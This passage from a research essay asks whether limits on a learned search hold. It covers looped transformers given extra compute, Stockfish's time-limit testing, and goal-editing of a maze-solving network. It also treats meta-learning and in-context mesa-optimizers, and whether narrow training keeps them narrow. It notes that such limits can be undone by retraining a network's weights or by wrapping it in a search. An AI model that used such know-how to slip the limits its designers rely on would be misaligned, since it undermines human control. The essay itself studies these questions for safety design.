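| Model | Loops in training | Accuracy with fewer loops | Accuracy with more loops |
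|---|---|---|---|
| SanSi, four-loop version | 4 | 70.8% at 4 | 69.6% at 8 |
| SanSi | 8 | 72.0% at 8 | 70.1% at 16 |
| UpLoop | up to 3 | 58.07% at 3 | 58.55% at 4 |
| dLoop | 0 to 3 extra | 79.15% at 2 extra | 78.17% at 3 extra |

The losses and the one gain are all small. SanSi also did no better with 16 loops than with 8 on problems that required longer chains of reasoning than those in training. In dLoop, accuracy fell with more loops even within the range used in training. One explanation in the paper is that each loop moves the model's internal activity further from what the final layers were trained to decode.

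*Agreement rather than normalisation keeps depth reusable in looped language models* (2026) supports this kind of explanation. It finds that extra loops are usable only while the model's final layers, which read out the answer, match the loop. Extra loops stay usable for longer if the loop settles as it repeats, as a path-independent network does. A model can therefore keep making progress internally but give worse answers because its final layers can't read the result.

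Even when extra loops help on harder problems, they may help only up to a limited number. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* studies a block trained to work out which points in a graph are connected. On harder graphs, the block's answers are completely correct over a limited range of extra loops and can get worse beyond it.

Chance in training also matters. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) compares networks trained to add binary numbers. Some looped networks could add numbers much longer than those in training, while others failed soon after the training length, even when the researchers scored each network at its best round. The looped networks' accuracy on long numbers varied about ten times as much between training runs as that of ordinary transformers. Two networks with the same score at the designer's time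 limit can therefore scale very differently.

A user can also give an ordinary transformer more computation by adding meaningless tokens, such as a row of dots, before it answers. A 32-layer network runs every layer on every dot, so 100 dots add 3,200 layer computations. But the longest chain of dependent steps is still 32, whereas each word of written reasoning lengthens it.

Dots could in principle help a network compare more moves in parallel, but they can't add steps to a calculation that already needs every layer. The network would also have to learn to use the dots to store useful intermediate results, and ordinary training text offers few chances to learn this.

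### How Stockfish's developers test for scaling

Stockfish's search already runs until the deadline, and its developers select changes to the program by testing them at set time limits. According to Stockfish's *Creating my first test*, a proposed change normally has to pass two tests. In the first, each player has 10 seconds for the game plus 0.1 seconds per move. In the second, each has 60 seconds plus 0.6 per move. Developers who expect a change to help mainly in longer games can ask for a test with 180 seconds, or with eight processor threads.

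The developers also tune numbers in the program, such as those that control when to skip a move. The tuning system plays short matches between a version with a slightly higher value and one with a slightly lower value, then moves the number towards the winner's value. The guide recommends the longer time limit for finding values that scale well with more time.

The best values depend on the time limit. Next Chess Move's *VLTC tuning* page records a set of values that made Stockfish weaker at short time limits and stronger at long ones.

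| Time limit | Games | Wins | Losses | Approximate rating change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 42,680 | 11,231 | 11,540 | −2.5 |
| Long | 53,448 | 14,782 | 14,437 | +2.2 |
| Very long | 123,336 | 33,465 | 33,007 | +1.3 |

In February 2022, Stockfish's developers tuned rules already known to behave differently at different time limits. The new values did very badly in short games, but the developers tried them in longer ones anyway, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20220217-1945* (2022). A designer who tested only short games would have rejected these values, and might also have kept changes that hurt play in longer ones. In May 2025, Stockfish's developers removed a recent change because it didn't seem to scale to longer games, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250513-1832* (2025).

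Most of Stockfish's progress persists in longer games. Stockfish 14 needs about 6 times as much time as Stockfish 17 to play equally well in 10-second games, and about 16 times as much in 60-second games. However, the developers test at both limits, so the comparison doesn't show what happens in games that last for hours. In the chess forum discussion *Stockfish scaling*, Rebel asked about longer time limits. Gary Linscott, who wrote the testing system, replied that such tests would be interesting but would occupy the machines for a very long time.

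Tuning also has a tiny effect compared with time. Choosing values for the wrong time limit changed Stockfish's rating by two or three points, while eight times as much time added 218. This fits Russell and Subramanian's speculation fairly well, since the overall design stayed good while the best settings shifted. Tuning a chess search on a slow computer will therefore do very little to limit its strength on a fast one.

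### Training choices that limit or extend a search

A designer who doesn't want a program to improve when given more time should avoid any loop that runs until the deadline. The safest choice is a network with separate weights for each layer and no memory between moves, because it has no loop to extend. If she needs a recurrent network, she can train it with the same number of rounds every time, show it the problem only at the start, and score only its final answer. Bansal and colleagues found overthinking, where extra rounds make the answers worse, under these conditions. But they don't reliably prevent improvement, since even the original maze networks gained from 5 extra rounds.

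Several changes that weaken the limit also have other benefits, so a designer could adopt one for those benefits and end up with a program that improves when given more time. Recall and random starting states make a network more robust. Varying the number of rounds in training lets one model serve both users who want fast answers and users who want better ones. In dLoop, for example, a model trained only with two extra loops scored 71.7 percent when it ran without them, compared with 75.0 percent for a model trained at several settings.

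Uncertain deadlines have a similar effect, since they favour programs that produce an answer early and keep improving it. A penalty on run time has the opposite effect, but in the maze experiment it only reduced the gain from extra rounds.

Someone else can also change the program later. UpLoop started as an ordinary language model with no loops, and further training gave it a block it could repeat. A fixed number of layers therefore limits a network only until someone with access to its weights retrains it. Its owner could also add a hand-written search around the network without changing the weights, as Leela's developers do.

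Before relying on a time limit, the designer could run the winning program with 2, 4, 8 and 100 times its usual computation. She would need to include problems harder than those in the contest, where extra time could help, and repeat the test for each newly trained network. For a recurrent network, she would also need to try new ways of reading out the answer, because the final layers might make the usual output worse while the search was still making progress.

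## Whether the learned search serves other tasks and goals

A faster computer would give the designer's chess program open-ended ability only if the search inside it accepted problems that never came up in her contest. She could test for this by changing one thing at a time:

- Change the goal but keep the rules, for example by asking the program to march its king across the board as quickly as possible.
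- Change the rules, for example by letting bishops jump over other pieces.
- Change the kind of task, from playing chess to planning a delivery route.

A search whose goal can be replaced might manage the king march but fail when bishops can jump, because it would mispredict where they can go. The delivery route is even harder, since the program may have no way to represent streets and parcels.

### Redirecting a maze-solving network

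In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tried to change a network's goal by editing its internal activity. The network, which has 15 layers and 3.5 million parameters, guides a player through a maze to a piece of cheese. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained it on mazes where the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes guided the player to it and sometimes toward the top-right corner.

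Mini and colleagues studied about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split. The network reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them. Using three distances in each maze, they could predict its choice with 82.4 percent accuracy. The straight-line distance from the split to the cheese, one of the three, affected the choice even after they controlled for the number of steps. It would not affect a planner that minimized only the length of the walk, so the network seems to favor cheese that is close in a straight line.

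About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels track the cheese's location. Replacing their activity with activity from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere changed the network's preferred move at the split in 40 percent of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the replacement changed the move in only 11 percent.

The researchers then raised just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers, in one of these channels. The network often walked to the matching part of the maze, as if the cheese were there. But the edit worked less well for squares far from the usual route to the top-right corner. In 13-by-13 mazes, the network's typical probability of taking each correct step towards a chosen square averaged 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all 11. At 0.7 per step, the network would complete a ten-step route without a mistake only about 3 percent of the time.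 Moving the cheese worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track it.

These results suggest that several competing influences guide the network, rather than one goal passed to a planner. Subtracting the activity associated with cheese made the network seek it less, but adding more of that activity had no effect. Adding activity associated with the top-right corner drew the network there, but subtracting it didn't keep the network away. Subtracting the cheese activity and adding the corner activity together produced both effects. The experiments don't show that the network plans its routes, and every edit involved the same kind of goal, reaching a location.

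The evidence of planning is stronger in the Sokoban network and Leela, but the later edits to them didn't introduce a new kind of goal either. The Sokoban edits changed only the routes boxes took to their targets. The Leela edit shifted the balance between look-ahead and caution, but the goal was still to win.

### Networks that learn how to learn

A program could also handle new tasks by working out each one as it runs. Hubinger's construction assumed that a small circuit given many tasks would do this, and in 2016 two groups trained recurrent networks that worked this way.

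In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a small network on 20,000 bandit problems, each consisting of 100 choices between two slot-machine arms with unknown chances of paying out. Before each choice, the network received its previous choice and reward. After training, they froze its weights and tested it on new problems. It adapted to each one using only its memory, and lost less reward than two standard strategies but more than the best known one. Without the reward information, it did no better than chance.

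The learned procedure was fitted to the machines used in training. In one set-up, the two arms' chances of winning always added up to 1, so a loss on the left arm was also evidence for the right. Networks trained this way did worse on machines with independent arms, where that inference is wrong. Performance suffered less when the chances changed but still added up to 1. Networks trained on chances of 25 and 75 percent also did well at 40 and 60 percent, where the better arm is harder to identify, but those trained only at 40 and 60 percent transferred poorly.

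The network could also learn to give up reward for information. On an 11-armed machine, one arm always paid 1 or less, but the amount indicated which of the other ten would pay 5. The remaining nine paid 1. The network learned to use the informative arm. With five pulls, using that arm first earns an average of 20.55, compared with 11 for trying the other ten in turn until one pays 5.

In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained a similar network to find a target in small mazes, with two attempts at each maze. They then tested it on new mazes, including larger ones with more time allowed.

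| Maze size | Solved on first attempt | Average steps, first attempt | Average steps, second attempt | Second attempt no longer than first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 by 5, as in training | 99.3% | 52.4 | 39.1 | 91.7% |
| 9 by 9 | 97.1% | 180.1 | 151.8 | 71.4% |

The network used what it had learned on the first attempt even in the larger mazes, though less reliably. These figures come from the best of several training runs, whose results varied greatly.

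Duan and colleagues also found that training can fail to find a better procedure that the same network could carry out. On machines with 50 arms and 500 pulls, their network earned 438.9 on average, while a strategy based on the Gittins index, a standard way of ranking the arms, earned 463.7. When they trained the same kind of network to copy that strategy, it did as well as the strategy itself.

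*Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this design as slow learning in the weights combined with fast adaptation in the network's memory. The fast adaptation need not be a search. A network that tries both arms and keeps the better one may only follow a fixed rule for what to do after each result, much as a network playing Pong responds to the position of the ball.

Wang and colleagues found a behavioural hint of something closer to planning. In a two-stage task, their network's choices depended on where each action usually led, a pattern that neuroscientists normally interpret as looking ahead. But they cautioned that there could be other explanations. The probabilities linking actions to places also stayed the same throughout training, so the network could have stored the right responses instead of looking ahead.

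### Gradient descent inside a transformer

Transformers can learn a task from examples in their input without changing their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) presents evidence that simple transformers do this by running gradient descent on the examples as they process them.

Suppose the input contains two examples of a hidden rule, 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, and the network has to find the multiplier. It starts with a guess of 0. Each step of gradient descent multiplies each example's input by its remaining error, sums the results, and adds 0.1 times that sum to the guess. The first step adds 0.1 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4), which gives 1. The next two steps give 1.5 and 1.75, approaching the correct answer of 2. If each layer performs one step, a three-layer network has to stop at 1.75.

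In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) looked for this process in transformers trained only to predict the next item in sequences, each generated by a different hidden rule. A simplified one-layer network learned to perform one step of gradient descent almost exactly. In standard transformers with three and seven layers, predictions improved over a sequence almost exactly as they would with three and seven steps of a related method. The fixed number of layers therefore limited the learned procedure but did not prevent it.

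They then froze the weights and changed the task. The input now consisted of separate pairs, each with a question and its answer, and the network had to answer a new question. The learned procedure carried over to this task, and its predictions improved as the network saw more pairs, but it did worse than the best method. During training, every item had helped to predict the next, so the network also used each answer to predict the following question. With 20 pairs, this produced 19 false connections.

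Von Oswald and colleagues call the procedure a mesa-optimizer. It repeatedly improves one candidate rather than comparing several, and its goal is always to reduce the squared error of its predictions. New examples change the problem it solves but not this goal, so it is much less flexible than a planner that can be given any goal.

Researchers disagree about which procedure transformers learn. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that they learn a faster method than gradient descent, one that also uses information about how the slope of the error changes. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that a one-layer linear transformer learns a step of gradient descent if its training data meet a certain condition, but generally not otherwise. The evidence that ordinary language models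 learn in context by gradient descent is weaker. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) compares in-context learning with actual gradient descent in LLaMa-7B and finds that the two change the model's outputs differently.

### What happens when training covers only some tasks

*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) directly tests whether restricting the training tasks keeps a learned procedure narrow. Each task was a hidden rule that multiplied each of ten input numbers by its own weight and added the results. The ten weights can be pictured as an arrow in ten-dimensional space. The researchers trained transformers only on tasks whose arrows lay within a certain angle of a central one, then tested them on tasks with arrows pointing in every direction.

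With training angles below about 120 degrees, the transformers did well on new rules inside the training range and worse on rules outside it. Above 120 degrees, they did about equally well on all rules, even those pointing the opposite way from the central arrow. In ten dimensions, about 94 percent of all directions lie within 120 degrees of any given arrow, so restricted training limited the learned procedure until the range covered nearly all directions. The limit was only partial, since some ability outside the range appeared from 45 degrees, which covers less than 1 percent of directions.

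Goddard and colleagues also found that, on their own tasks, the narrow transformers beat least squares, the standard way to fit such a rule, when they had few examples. With ten unknown weights, least squares needs ten examples to find them exactly. A network trained within 15 degrees of the central arrow can start by guessing that arrow, which leaves at most about 7 percent of the squared error of always answering zero. A contest that gives programs little information about each task will therefore tend to favour specialists, as long as the tasks resemble one another.

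To learn the general procedure, a network needs many training tasks as well as a wide range of them. When Goddard and colleagues varied the angle and the number of training rules, networks trained on few rules fitted those rules and failed on new ones. Networks trained on many rules from a narrow range handled new rules within that range, and only those trained on many rules from a wide range learned the general procedure.

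The range of training tasks may not have to be continuous. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a simple one-layer model only on rules from flat slices of the space of possible rules. Training on several slices let the model handle unseen rules between them, but training on one slice did not. If larger networks behave the same way, adding a second narrow task to the first could produce a procedure that covers more than those two tasks.

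A procedure can be general in one respect and narrow in another. In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025) trained transformers to continue polynomials, including straight lines, from examples. The training polynomials had coefficients between −1 and 1. The table shows the results for straight lines when the tests allowed larger coefficients. The last column compares the error with that of always answering zero.

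| Range of coefficients | Mean squared error | Share of the error from answering zero |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1, as in training | 0.000009 | 0.002% |
| −2 to 2 | 0.04 | 2% |
| −3 to 3 | 0.62 | 16% |
| −5 to 5 | 4.29 | 39% |
| −10 to 10 | 27.06 | 61% |

Least squares solves all of these problems exactly. Naim and colleagues traced part of the failure to the transformer's last step, which rescales its internal activity and so limits the size of its answers. But networks trained without that step also failed. The networks also tended to concentrate on a few examples when the numbers were unfamiliar. Longer training and a wider training range changed the size of the errors but didn't remove the pattern. These findings are compatible with the results of Goddard and colleagues, who changed the direction of the weights but usually kept their overall size the same.

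Gradient descent itself can fail in this way if its step size suits only the training data. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) derives a formula for simplified networks trained on inputs with one fixed pattern of variation. When each input is a single number, the formula implies that each layer multiplies the remaining error by 1 − *r*, where *r* is the variance of the new inputs divided by the variance in training. Each layer halves the error if *r* is 1.5 but doubles it if *r* is 3, so in the second case more computation makes the answer worse, and ten layers make the error 1,024 times larger.

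*Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) studies a transformer that writes out its intermediate guesses. The paper proves that the learned procedure still works when the inputs vary differently from those in training, provided the change stays within limits set by the step size.

### Changing the kind of task

All the tasks in those experiments have the same form. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) varied the tasks more. They trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack, then tested it on mazes and the code-breaking game Mastermind. The model had three attempts at each puzzle and could see its earlier attempts. Training rewarded the total number of successes, so the model could gain by using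 an early attempt to explore.

| Training on the five games | Mazes solved on third attempt | Mastermind solved on third attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 27% |
| One attempt at a time | 45% | 21% |
| Three attempts together | 55% | 59% |

This is good evidence that a model can learn a way of learning that carries over to new games. It is weaker evidence about a program built for one task. The model had already trained on a huge amount of text, which probably included descriptions of mazes and Mastermind, and it wrote out its reasoning before each move. Mastermind also resembles Wordle, since in both the player finds a hidden sequence from feedback on each guess. Mazes are a bigger change, but much of the improvement on them also appeared after training on single attempts.

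Results are more modest without such broad preparation. *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that entirely new environments remained difficult for every method it tested, although more varied training helped.

A person can also use a narrow procedure for a new task by translating that task into one the procedure already handles. *ICR-RL* (2025) turns reinforcement learning into a series of prediction problems and gives them to a model trained only to predict from examples. The model helps solve a kind of task it never trained on, but the surrounding program does the translation. A chess search would be harder to reuse this way, because few practical problems can be written as chess positions.

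### Narrow tasks and hard tasks

The experiments on learned learning procedures mostly support Drexler's suggestion that narrow training keeps ability narrow. Networks relied on whatever their training tasks had in common, and often failed when that changed. But chess positions vary so much that a contest limited to chess can still favour a search that works in almost any position.

The maze argument concerns a different pressure, the space needed to store the answer to even one hard problem. The networks that memorized a few urns don't refute it, because an urn's mixture takes far less space to store than a long route. The networks that learned to solve large mazes don't confirm it either, because they trained on many small mazes rather than a single long one. Even if the argument is right, it predicts a program that solves other mazes, not one that plans deliveries or plays chess.

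A direct test would be to train networks of several sizes on one very long maze, with some networks too small to store the route, and then give them new mazes. It would support the argument if the small networks learned the long maze and could also solve the new ones.

Testing whether a chess search can serve other goals would require a different experiment. Researchers could give the same small amount of training on a new goal or a changed rule to two networks that play equally well, one with strong evidence of look-ahead and one without. If the network with look-ahead learned much faster, that would suggest it was reusing its search. Repeating the comparison at several computation budgets would show whether a tighter budget makes the search less reusable. Existing experiments leave this question open because they mainly varied the tasks.
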